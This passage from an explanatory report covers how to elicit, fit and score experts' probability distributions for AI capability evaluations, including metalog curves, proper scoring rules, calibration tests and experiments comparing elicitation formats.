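where the numbers *a* and *b* set the shape. The software looks for the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of squared differences between the expert's probabilities and the curve's. With two adjustable numbers it usually can't match three answers exactly. For Forecaster A's quartiles (10%, 16% and 26%), the best fit has *a* ≈ 1.9 and *b* ≈ 8.3, and puts 26%, 48% and 76% of the probability below them instead of 25%, 50% and 75%. That is probably close enough for most purposes.

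Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review families of curves that pass exactly through the expert's values, because the formula takes those values as its inputs. Several of these need three quantiles placed symmetrically around the median, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. To match more, the analyst can use the metalog family. Its formula gives the value *Q* that corresponds to each cumulative probability *u*, and with five terms it is

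*Q*(*u*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂*L* + *a*₃(*u* − ½)*L* + *a*₄(*u* − ½) + *a*₅(*u* − ½)², where *L* = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

The expert's five quantiles give five equations for the five unknown coefficients. For a score with limits at 0% and 100%, the analyst first converts each value *x* to ln(*x*/(100 − *x*)), applies the formula, and converts back. Occasionally the resulting curve is invalid because it turns downwards somewhere, so that a higher probability corresponds to a lower value. The analyst must then use an approximate fit. Forecaster A's answers produce a valid metalog curve, which gives a 19% chance of a result above 30%, close to the 21% from straight lines.

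### The tails belong to the analyst

The choice of curve matters much more outside the expert's outermost answers. Suppose that Forecaster A had given only her quartiles. The analyst could then have used any of these curves:

| Curve fitted to 10%, 16% and 26% | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 4% | 41% |
| Myerson | 5% | 53% |
| Bounded Johnson | 4% | 55% |
| Myerson with heavier tails | 5% | 60% |
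| Straight lines to 0% and 100% | 2% | 85% |
| *What she says when asked* | *4%* | *45%* |

Perepolkin and colleagues review the Myerson and Johnson curves, among others. Both curves match her quartiles exactly, and so do the straight lines, so her three answers give no reason to favour a 95% quantile of 53% over one of 85%.

Oakley's example shows the same thing with SHELF's software. Two imaginary experts agree on quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote, and the software fits nine smooth curves to them. The curves are within three percentage points of each other at those three values, but their 5% quantiles range from 2% to 17% and their 95% quantiles from 49% to 64%. Joining the quartiles with straight lines instead gives a 5% quantile of 5% and a 95% quantile of 88%.

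Safety planners often care most about the upper tail, so they should not leave it to the software's default. One remedy, which both Dstl and Oakley include as a step, is to show the expert the fitted curve's 5% and 95% quantiles and ask whether she agrees. If her own 95% quantile is higher than the curve's, Perepolkin and colleagues suggest switching to a family with heavier tails. Asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles at the outset is more direct, though O'Hagan doubts that people can judge them well. Even then, the tail beyond the 95% quantile depends on the choice of curve. With all five of Forecaster A's answers, her 99% quantile is 58% on the metalog curve and 89% on straight lines.

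### Limits and pile-ups

Benchmark scores usually fall between 0% and 100%, but many standard curves extend beyond that range. Suppose an expert gives a median of 95% and quartiles of 90% and 98%. A symmetrical normal curve with the same median and the same distance between its quartiles would put about a fifth of its probability on scores above 100%. It would also miss the skew in her answers, since the lower quartile is five points from the median and the upper quartile only three. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a website based on SHELF, offers a beta curve scaled to limits the user enters. For task length, where experts tend to think in multiples, a lognormal curve is a natural choice because it becomes a normal curve on a scale where each step doubles the length.

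A bounded curve still can't assign any probability to a result of exactly 0% or 100%, and such results are quite likely in some evaluations. If the true success rate among novices is 2%, a group of 77 has a 21% chance of producing no successes. On a benchmark of 48 problems, a model that solves each one with 97% probability has a 23% chance of a perfect score. (Both figures assume independent attempts.) An expert who knew the true rate among novices was 2% should therefore give zero as both her 5% and 20% quantiles, and no smooth curve passes through both. Planners can ask for the probability of a result at the limit, then separately for a distribution over the remaining results. In a density format, they can give "exactly 0%" and "exactly 100%" their own bins.

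### Two peaks

Smooth curves also fail when a belief has two peaks. Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond was about 93% or 56%, depending on how testers treated the questions that its safeguards diverted. Suppose an expert had foreseen this but didn't know which treatment the testers would choose. She might have put half her probability between 50% and 60% and the other half between 90% and 96%. Her quartiles would be about 55% and 93%, and any score from 60% to 90% would be a valid median. If she said 75%, straight lines through the three values would assign about 40% of the probability to scores between 60% and 90%, a range she considers practically impossible.

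She could show the gap by leaving the bins between 60% and 90% empty. The analyst would have to use her bins as they are, because fitting a single-peaked curve to them would fill the gap again. It is better to ask her how likely each treatment is and what her distribution would be under each. The analyst can then average the two distributions, weighting each by the probability she gave its treatment.

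Dallow and colleagues used this approach for drugs that might not work at all. They found that with a single-peaked curve, experts who thought a drug might have no effect, but couldn't imagine it doing harm, tended to shift their whole distribution upwards to avoid negative values. GSK therefore asked first for the probability that the drug had any benefit, and then for the size of the benefit if it had one. In the paper's example, experts give a 40% probability to no benefit, shown as a spike at zero, and spread the other 60% over positive effects.

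An uplift trial has the same structure. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI help makes no difference, in which case the AI-assisted group should do about as well as the internet-only group. She gives an 80% chance that the AI-assisted success rate will be below 10% if AI makes no difference, and a 20% chance if it helps. Her overall chance of a rate below 10% is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The 30% chance of no difference puts a spike at zero in her distribution for the true difference between the groups. Random variation moves the observed difference by several points in either direction, so a forecast of the observed difference should have a broad hump around zero instead of a spike.

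## How is a distribution scored once the result is known?

Suppose 6% of the AI-assisted group succeeded. Forecaster A's quantiles were 4%, 10%, 16%, 26% and 45%. Her median was ten percentage points too high, but she had given a result of 6% or lower about a one-in-nine chance. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a distribution and an outcome into a single number, the score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward, so higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the later literature treats it as a loss, so lower is better.

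### Rules that reward honesty

Some scoring rules that seem sensible reward false confidence. Suppose planners ask Forecaster A whether the result will be below 20%, and promise her £1 for each percentage point of probability she gives to the correct answer. She believes there is a 60% chance that it will. If she says so, she has a 60% chance of £60 and a 40% chance of £40, or £52 on average. If she says she is certain that it will, she has a 60% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of nothing, or £60 on average.

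The Brier score removes this temptation by squaring the errors. It adds the squared error of the "yes" probability to that of the "no" probability, which gives a loss between 0 and 2. An honest 60% costs her 0.32 if the answer is yes and 0.72 if it is no, so she expects to lose 0.48. Claiming certainty costs nothing if she is right and 2 if she is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.8. In general, if she believes the probability is *b* and reports *p*, her expected loss is

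2(*p* − *b*)² + 2*b*(1 − *b*).

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, her expected score can be split into a term she can't change and a term that is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes.

Gneiting and Raftery compared proper and improper scoring rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested. The researchers multiplied the spread by various factors and found which factor gave the best average score under each rule. The best factors under four proper rules ranged from 1.62 to 2.41, correctly indicating that the original forecasts were too narrow. The best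 factors under two improper rules were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have led a forecaster to claim almost no uncertainty. One of these improper rules was the probability that a forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the outcome.

### Scoring quantiles

Quantiles need their own scoring rules. *Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009) shows that rules designed for probabilities give experts the wrong incentives when they state quantiles. Scoring each quantile by its squared distance from the outcome doesn't work either, because an expert would minimise her expected loss by stating the mean of her distribution for all five quantiles.

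The standard choice is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile at level *q*, a stated value *x* and an outcome *y*, it is

*q*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is at or above *x*, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) otherwise.

For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the stated value and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. If an expert raises her value by one point, her penalty falls by 0.95 if the outcome is higher and rises by 0.05 if it is lower. Raising the value reduces her expected penalty until she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the outcome is higher, so her best answer is her true 95% quantile.

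People make similar adjustments in everyday life. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) give the example of someone who expects a project to take ten days. She will say twelve if finishing late is worse than finishing early, and eight if finishing early is worse. They use this tendency to obtain quantiles without mentioning probabilities, by asking for several predictions with different penalties for guessing too high and too low.

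Forecaster B expected much more from the models than Forecaster A did. With an outcome of 6%, their losses are:

| Quantile | A's value | A's loss | B's value | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.10 | 15% | 8.55 |
| 25% | 10% | 3.00 | 30% | 18.00 |
| 50% | 16% | 5.00 | 40% | 17.00 |
| 75% | 26% | 5.00 | 50% | 11.00 |
| 95% | 45% | 1.95 | 65% | 2.95 |
| **Mean** | | **3.0** | | **11.5** |

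A useful comparison for these means is the score of someone who knows nothing. A person who considered every result from 0% to 100% equally likely would state 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and have a mean loss of 11.6. Weather forecasters often report such comparisons as a skill score, the share of the reference forecast's loss that the forecaster avoided. Forecaster A's would be 74% and Forecaster B's 1%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Dividing by the reference's loss gives extra weight to outcomes where the reference does well, so the expert has a reason to shift her forecast towards them. Planners can therefore report skill scores but shouldn't base experts' pay on them.

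The S-score is a proper scoring rule for quantile forecasts. It is essentially the pinball loss combined across the quantiles, and lower scores are better. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues used it in an experiment on question formats, reported in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, which the next section covers.

The pinball loss is in the units of the outcome, so planners can't average a loss in percentage points with a loss in hours. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues make questions comparable in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by dividing each error by the historical standard deviation of the quantity. That works for petrol prices, but a new evaluation has no history. If earlier models' scores are available, planners could use their spread instead. They should fix the scale before the result is known so that nobody can choose it to favour a particular forecaster.

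If an expert gives only a range, planners can use the interval score. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Forecaster A's range of 4% to 45% contains the outcome, so her score is its width, 41. Forecaster B's range of 15% to 65% misses the outcome by nine points, so his score is 50 + 180 = 230.

### Scoring bins

Forecaster A's distribution, converted into bins, gave 8% to results below 5%, 17% to 5–10%, 35% to 10–20%, 30% to 20–40% and 10% to anything higher. The ordinary multi-category Brier score adds up the squared errors of all five bins, which gives her 0.92. She would have received the same score if she had swapped the 35% and the 10%, even though that would have put much more probability far from the outcome.

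The ordinal Brier score takes the order of the bins into account by treating each cut between them as a yes/no forecast.

| Question | A's probability | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5%? | 8% | No | 0.01 |
| Below 10%? | 25% | Yes | 1.13 |
| Below 20%? | 60% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Below 40%? | 90% | Yes | 0.02 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.37** |

With the swap, her ordinal score would rise to 0.56. Forecaster B's answers, converted in the same way, score 0.98.

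Any two results in the same bin produce the same score, so Forecaster A would also score 0.37 if the result were 9%. An expert can therefore get a perfect score by putting 100% of the probability in the right bin, whereas a perfect pinball loss requires all five quantiles to equal the exact result. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, when a result was far from what one would expect, only poor forecasters who had made a lucky extreme guess got perfect bin scores.

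### Scoring the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the ordinal Brier score from a few cuts to every possible value. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. If *F*(*x*) is the expert's probability of a result at or below *x*, and *y* is the outcome, the loss is

∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 for values below it. This equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so the CRPS is also in the units of the outcome. For a single-number forecast, it is simply the distance from the outcome. If Forecaster A had said only "16%", she would have lost 10 points. With straight lines joining her quantiles, her full distribution loses 7.1.

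The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the density at the outcome, which here was 6%. Forecaster A put 20% of her probability between 4% and 10%, or about 3.3% per point, so her score is −ln(0.033) = 3.4. Forecaster B put about 0.33% per point around 6%, so his score is 5.7. The scores differ by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, because her density there was ten times his.

The two scores treat near misses differently. Suppose Forecaster C agrees with Forecaster A on the median but is far more confident, with quantiles of 14%, 15%, 16%, 17% and 18%.

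| Score on an outcome of 6% | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pinball loss | 3.0 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| CRPS | 7.1 | 25.1 | 8.8 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Forecaster C put most of his probability about ten points from the outcome, and Forecaster B put most of his about thirty-four points away. The CRPS reflects this difference, but the logarithmic score depends only on the density at 6%, which was almost equally low for both. The statistician José Bernardo, whom Gneiting and Raftery quote, argued that only the probability a scientist gave to the immediate neighbourhood of the truth should count. Meteorologists have disagreed, and they seem right for most AI evaluations, because a developer who prepared for 16% is better prepared for 6% than one who prepared for 40%.

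The logarithmic score is more useful than the CRPS for judging the tails. Suppose two experts give nearly identical forecasts, except that one gives a result above 30% a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. If the result is 40%, their CRPS differs by less than 0.2 points, but their logarithmic scores differ by about 4.6 if their tails have the same shape. Planners would therefore learn little from the CRPS about whether an expert wrongly ruled out an alarming result. Alternatively, they can give more weight in the CRPS to important values, such as those above the developer's alarm level, and the rule remains proper.

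However, the logarithmic score depends heavily on the analyst's choice of curve. With straight lines, Forecaster C's logarithmic score is 5.6, but with a normal curve that matches his 90% range, it is about 35. His CRPS changes only from 8.8 to 9.3. The logarithmic score is also infinite if the expert gave no probability to the actual outcome, and an expert with twenty chips may well leave some bins empty without meaning that those results are impossible. Gneiting and Raftery found the logarithmic score highly sensitive to extreme cases in their weather data and consider the CRPS an attractive alternative.

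Forecasters can also exploit the logarithmic score when the outcome can take only certain values, because it rewards very high densities at exactly those values. This happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. In a group of 77 novices, the success rate can only be a multiple of 1/77, so an expert could put narrow spikes at 5.19%, 6.49% and so on. Planners can prevent this by asking for probabilities of whole numbers of successes, or by using the CRPS.

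### How many results does a calibration test need?

Forecaster A's 50% range was 10% to 26%, and the result fell outside it, but one miss is almost no evidence about her calibration. A well-calibrated expert's 50% ranges will contain between two and eight of ten independent results 98% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, planners could therefore reject the hypothesis that she is well calibrated only if her ranges contained zero, one, nine or ten of the ten results.

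Such a test rarely detects an expert's overconfidence. If her "50%" ranges contain the outcome only 30% of the time, a test on ten results will detect the problem about 15% of the time. Planners would need around 50 results for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Wide ranges are more informative when the overconfidence is severe. If an expert's 95% ranges contain only 65% of the outcomes, as in the worst of the experiments O'Hagan describes, a test on ten results will detect it about three times in four.

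These calculations assume that results are independent, but AI evaluation results often aren't. If an expert underestimates a new model, that single mistake may make her forecasts too low on all ten benchmarks. Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed about the wet-lab trial gave many forecasts of the AI-assisted success rate, but the trial produced only one such rate to check them against. Even large projects accumulate results slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* assesses 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, but on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

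Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. An expert could achieve perfect calibration on 50% ranges by answering "0% to 100%" to half the questions and giving absurd ranges that always miss for the rest. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated. But checking average width and the share of hits can still be misleading. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts, they compared 95% ranges based on the true distribution with ranges from another method. Both sets contained the outcome 95% of the time, and the other method's ranges were narrower on average (3.79 against 4.00). However, the other method's ranges shrank to a single point exactly when uncertainty was greatest, and their average interval score was worse (10.64 against 9.55).

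Finding out which expert is better also takes many results. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a simulated tournament of 50 yes/no questions in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

One way around the shortage is to test experts on other questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. But the test measures general forecasting skill, so a virologist with a mediocre score may still know more than anyone else about what novices get wrong in the laboratory.

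### Paying for accuracy

If planners pay experts according to a proper score, an expert who cares only about her average payment should report what she believes. But many people dislike risk, and may widen or shift their distributions to avoid the worst payments. Eyting and Schmidt therefore pay in chances to win a fixed prize. A better score makes the prize more likely but no larger, so an expert who wants the prize should maximise her expected score. Eyting and Schmidt acknowledge that experiments disagree about whether this makes people behave as if they were indifferent to risk.

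Experts may also find the formulas hard to follow. *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs* (Leo and Stelnicki, 2025) replaces them with a list of choices. To find Forecaster A's 75% quantile, planners would ask whether she prefers a 75% chance of £10 or a bet that pays £10 if the result is below 40%. They would then repeat the question with 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%. She would take the bet at 30% but not at 25%, so her quantile lies between 25% and 30%. One of her choices, picked at random, determines her payment, which gives her a reason to answer each question honestly. The method assumes, among other things, that her choices wouldn't change if the prize were £20. It also needs a separate list for every quantile.

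For practice questions, a simpler rule may be better even if it is improper. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues that properness is sometimes worth giving up for feedback that people understand. This makes sense for teaching, but when money depends on the score, experts have a reason to look for weaknesses in the rule. A prize for the best forecaster on the panel is especially risky because it can make the contest improper even when the scoring rule is proper. Someone with little chance of winning through an honest forecast may do better with an extreme one, since coming last is no worse than coming second.

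Payment motivates experts less when results come late. A modest sum in 2030 gives an expert little reason to spend another hour on a forecast today, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is still developing ways to reward truthful long-run forecasts. For questions about when a threshold will be crossed, planners can at least pay in stages. If an expert gave probabilities for a crossing by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, planners can score the first when 2027 ends.

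Experts may also care about what the planners do with the forecast, and this problem is harder to solve. Eyting and Schmidt explicitly assume that the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. Suppose planners deduct £10 from Forecaster A's payment for each point of CRPS. If she raised her whole distribution by ten points to make the developer more cautious, her expected CRPS would rise by only about 2.4 points, costing her about £24 on average. That would hardly deter an expert who thinks that stronger safeguards could prevent a pandemic, or one whose employer wants an early release. Few planners could afford payments large enough to outweigh such motives. They would do better to ask about conflicts of interest and have each expert write down her reasons, so that others can challenge a forecast before anyone acts on it.

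## Which format gives better distributions?

Experiments comparing the formats disagree about which is better. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas and colleagues (2008) tested two methods from decision analysis. In the fixed-probability method, participants compared values of an uncertain quantity with the chance shown on a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size stayed the same. In the fixed-value method, the value stayed the same and participants judged its probability. The fixed-value method was slightly but consistently better. Its answers followed the correct increasing order better, and the resulting quantiles were more accurate and precise. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

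Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, recommend quantiles. In their experiment, scores for quantile forecasts were a more reliable measure of forecasting skill, although participants made more errors in that format.

No format is best on every measure, and the disagreement is partly about what "better" means. Some experiments measure how closely people can reproduce a distribution they have just seen, and others measure how well people forecast real events. A format can also be judged by how well it separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, or by how easy it is to use.

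### Reproducing a known distribution

Researchers can't observe an expert's belief to check whether her stated distribution matches it. They can get around this by giving everyone the same information first. Goldstein and Rothschild showed 619 online workers 100 numbers between 1 and 10, for 0.6 seconds each, and asked what another 100 numbers from the same source would look like. Some participants built a histogram by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others gave quantiles, though the question avoided the word. They imagined the new numbers lined up from smallest to largest and stated the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th.

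The histograms were much more accurate. When the researchers read the same seven values off them, the average error was 0.94, compared with 2.09 for the direct answers. Ranges that should have held 80% of the numbers held about 82% on average with histograms, but only 48% with direct answers.

Confusion accounts for much of this gap. Only about 40% of the people who answered directly gave seven values in rising order. Among those people, the average error was still 26% larger than with histograms. But when the researchers averaged everyone's answers before comparing them with the truth, the two methods were equally accurate.

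The task also suited the histogram. The numbers could take only ten values and each had its own column, so a poor choice of bins couldn't distort the answers. Participants were also recalling frequencies they had seen a minute earlier, whereas an expert forecasting an unreleased model's score has no such sample to recall.

Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, borrowed the flashing display and got a different result. They recruited about 3,600 online workers and showed them 100 made-up election results, drawn from one of four distributions. Each participant then answered in one of five formats:

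- **Own range, then probabilities.** The participant names the most likely result, a lower limit and an upper limit, then gives probabilities for the two limits. The format comes from work by the economist Charles Manski.
- **Quartiles.** The participant gives the median and the 25% and 75% quantiles. The survey then asks whether the four resulting ranges are equally likely and allows corrections.
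- **Balls in bins.** The participant places 100 balls in columns, as in the earlier experiment.
- **Outer thresholds.** The participant names the most likely result, then gives the probability of a result below 40% and above 60%.
- **Inner thresholds.** The same, with 45% and 55%.

The researchers fitted a beta curve to the answers in each group and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far it was from the true distribution. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The table covers participants who passed two attention checks, about 60% of the total.

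| Format | Centred on 50%, small spread | Centred on 50%, large spread | Centred on 67%, small spread | Centred on 67%, large spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own range, then probabilities | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Quartiles | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Balls in bins | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Outer thresholds | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| Inner thresholds | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1.48 |

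(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the columns because of rounding.)

Quartiles were the most accurate format when the results centred on 50%, and among the least accurate when they centred on 67% with a large spread. Leemann and colleagues call the 67% distributions asymmetric and suggest that people with a symmetric belief can check their quartiles by placing them at equal distances from the median. But the 67% distributions are only slightly skewed, so the lower accuracy may be due to their centre as much as their shape. Participants' answers tended to shift towards 50%. For example, in the 67% case with a small spread, the average curve from balls in bins centred on 60%.

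The question about equally likely ranges reduced the quartile format's worst-case divergence from 0.98 to 0.47. Even with that question, quartiles were the only format that produced overconfident distributions. In one case, the true standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points and the average answer implied 5.1. The other formats produced distributions that were too wide.

Differences in design help explain why balls in bins beat quantiles in one experiment and lost in the other. In the second, the election results could take any value, so the bins no longer matched the possible outcomes one to one. Leemann and colleagues also asked only for quartiles, which are easier to judge than the smallest and largest of 100 values, and let people correct them. They then fitted every group's answers with a beta curve, the family that had generated the results. A histogram can show an unusual shape,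 but that doesn't help if the analyst already knows the true shape.

Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, used a task that required no memory. Their 372 participants, also online workers, saw a histogram and had 15 or 45 seconds to copy it using one of four on-screen tools. An empty chart scored 0 and a perfect copy scored 100. A finished copy with a fifth of its probability in the wrong bins would score 60.

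| Tool | 7 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins | Screens left almost untouched, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn line | 69 | 62 | 52 | 1.0 |
| One slider per bin | 70 | 52 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Typed numbers | 64 | 43 | 20 | 4.1 |
| Ready-made curve with three handles | 48 | 46 | 48 | 11.4 |

Crosetto and de Haan developed the drawn-line tool, but they preregistered their prediction that it would do best. It did best overall, mostly because sliders and typed numbers did much worse when there were many bins. The ready-made curve, which they modelled on the forecasting website Metaculus's tool, was especially poor at reproducing shapes with two peaks. Its scores were low partly because participants put in little effort, since the starting curve earned them some money before they changed it.

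The time limit affects the ranking. On the four screens with seven bins and 45 seconds, sliders averaged 80, typed numbers 76, and the drawn line 72. An expert with ten minutes and six bins therefore probably doesn't need special software. If planners want thirty bins, they should let the expert draw the distribution.

### Forecasting real events

The same participants forecast New York City's highest temperature on 4 July 2022 two weeks in advance, using 31 bins of two degrees Fahrenheit. About 8% of those who used sliders and 7% of those who typed numbers put all their probability in a single bin, but nobody who drew a line or used a ready-made curve did. Hardly anyone can be certain of a temperature to within two degrees that early, so these participants were probably saving themselves work.

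The actual high was 85°F. The average forecast was 85.0°F with sliders and 87.6°F with the drawn line, but people who drew a line scored better individually under two proper scoring rules. The slider users' large errors had cancelled out in the average. Planners would have preferred the sliders if they read only the group's average, but the line if they needed each expert's distribution. Both conclusions are based on one day's weather.

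Zhu and colleagues used many more events, but their aim was to find out which format makes it easier to identify good forecasters. Their 1,147 participants, recruited online, took part in five surveys that asked for forecasts of quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate. In the quantile format, participants gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins. For the exchange rate, the bins were below 80 roubles, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more.

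There were five sets of six questions. The fifth survey gave each person the same two sets as the first, but with the formats swapped. For example, someone who answered set A in quantiles and set B in bins in the first survey answered set A in bins and set B in quantiles in the fifth. Each person's two scores in a given format therefore came from different questions. If a format measures skill well, people who do well on one set in that format should also do well on the other.

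| Measure | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's scores in the first and fifth surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of variance in those scores that the three middle surveys predicted | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of a six-question set (lowest to highest) | 0.54–0.76 | 0.06–0.56 |

Internal consistency measures how consistently the same people forecast better across the questions in a set, with a maximum of 1. It was higher for quantiles than for bins in every set and both surveys. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the correlations imply that planners would need about 24 bin questions to rank people as reliably as they could with six quantile questions.

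This is partly because bins discard information. Suppose one forecaster expects an exchange rate of 91 roubles and another expects 94, but both put 80% in the bin from 90 to 95 and spread the rest the same way. They will receive identical scores whatever the rate turns out to be. If they gave quantiles instead, their answers would differ by about three roubles at every level, and so would their errors. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the range of bin scores shrank when a result was close to what people expected, so good and poor forecasters received similar scores.

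Bins also limit how badly anyone can score. Someone who expects 300 roubles can only put all her probability in the top bin, as someone who expects 100 would, but her quantile score would be terrible. If people who make wild errors keep making them, quantile scores will be more consistent than bin scores from one survey to the next. Some of the extra reliability may therefore come from identifying careless or confused participants, which is useful when recruiting from the public but less useful when every candidate is a virologist.

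Participants found the quantile format more confusing. Some gave their five values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if they were sketching a bell curve. Someone who misunderstands the question in the first survey may well misunderstand it again in the fifth, which would raise the correlation without measuring any knowledge of exchange rates. However, people who were accurate in the middle surveys also tended to be accurate in the other two, while the less accurate varied widely. This suggests the format can be used to identify people who are reliably good as well as those who are reliably bad.

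Zhu and colleagues conclude that quantiles measure forecasting skill better than bins, but that forecasters need to be asked for them more clearly. The study doesn't show that quantiles produce more accurate distributions, because the researchers scored quantiles with the S-score and bins with the ordinal Brier score, which are on different scales. A format can also rank forecasters reliably even if the distributions it produces are consistently biased.

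### Beliefs without a known answer

Planners usually have no known distribution to check answers against and, at first, no result either. They can instead ask the same person in two formats and see whether the answers agree. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) did this with several thousand American households in November 2020, when inflation was 1.2%.

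In one question, participants divided 100% among ten bins for inflation over the next year. Five bins covered rising prices, up to "12% or more", and five covered falling prices in the same steps. In another question, participants chose their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divided 100 points among them. They also gave a single prediction.

Participants often gave very different distributions in the two formats. On average, each participant's two ranges of possible inflation overlapped by only 35%. The average probability of falling prices was about 33% with bins and 1.3% with self-chosen scenarios. The researchers had excluded anyone whose single prediction was below −1%, so few of the remaining participants can have thought falling prices likely.

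People's tendency to spread probability over whatever categories they are offered explains some of this. About 29% of participants put some probability in all ten bins, including one for prices falling by 12% or more, which last happened in 1921. But an even spread would put 50% on falling prices, so for this tendency alone to raise the probability from 1.3% to 33%, participants would have had to move two-thirds of the way towards an even spread. Something else probably contributed, and Boctor and colleagues suspect that some people confused inflation with deflation in the bin question.

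The bins also compressed high expectations. When a participant's single prediction was one point higher, the mean of their bin distribution was only 0.11 points higher, compared with 0.61 points for their scenarios. Someone who expected 20% inflation had to use the top bin, for 12% or more, which the analysts treated as ending at 16%. The bins also produced wider distributions. After an adjustment for outliers, the average standard deviation was 4.0 percentage points with bins and 1.4 with scenarios.

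Boctor and colleagues think scenarios may be the better format, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the formats differ. Scenarios agree better with the single predictions, but people type numbers freely in both, so anyone who tends to type large numbers will do so in both. About a quarter of participants also used the scenario format to effectively give a single inflation rate with 100% probability. Inflation turned out to be 6.9%, closer to the typical scenario average (4.1%) than to the typical bin average (2.5%), but one year's inflation is weak evidence. For unemployment, where the bins covered a wider range of plausible results, the two formats agreed better, with an overlap of nearly 60%.

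Planners of AI evaluations could easily make the same mistake with task length. If the top bin is "16 hours or more", an expert who expects 20 hours and one who expects 200 will give the same answer. The bin edges may also lead experts to think that the planners consider 16 hours extreme.

All of these participants were members of the public. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) worked with specialists instead in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. They invited 27 cancer doctors and urologists, interviewed seven, and got complete answers from six. The main question was what proportion of patients with advanced prostate cancer would become paraplegic if their spinal cord became compressed after a hormone surge at the start of treatment.

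Each doctor answered in two formats, in random order. In the histogram format, they placed 20 crosses on a chart. In the hybrid format, they gave their lowest, highest and most likely values, then assigned probabilities to four intervals that a formula derived from those values. The combined distribution had a mean of 10% with the histogram and 14% with the hybrid, and was slightly narrower with the histogram.

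The doctors who completed the task found the histogram a little easier (a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3.5) but thought the hybrid method reflected their beliefs slightly better (4.5 against 4). Five of the seven said they would choose the hybrid method next time, and one said it made them think more carefully. The seventh doctor, who protested that "It can't be done with 20 crosses!", never finished the histogram.

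The choice of format did not affect the decision the study was meant to inform. The new treatment cost between £162,600 and £175,500 for each additional year of healthy life, depending on the format and on how Grigore and colleagues weighted the doctors. Both figures are far above the £20,000 to £30,000 that the UK's health service is usually willing to pay. The difference of four percentage points between the two averages would have mattered only in a much closer decision, such as an uplift trial with an alarm level of 12%, which falls between them.

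### When AI researchers answer in both formats

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey by the research group AI Impacts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed its 2023 round. For each milestone, half of the respondents named the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years.

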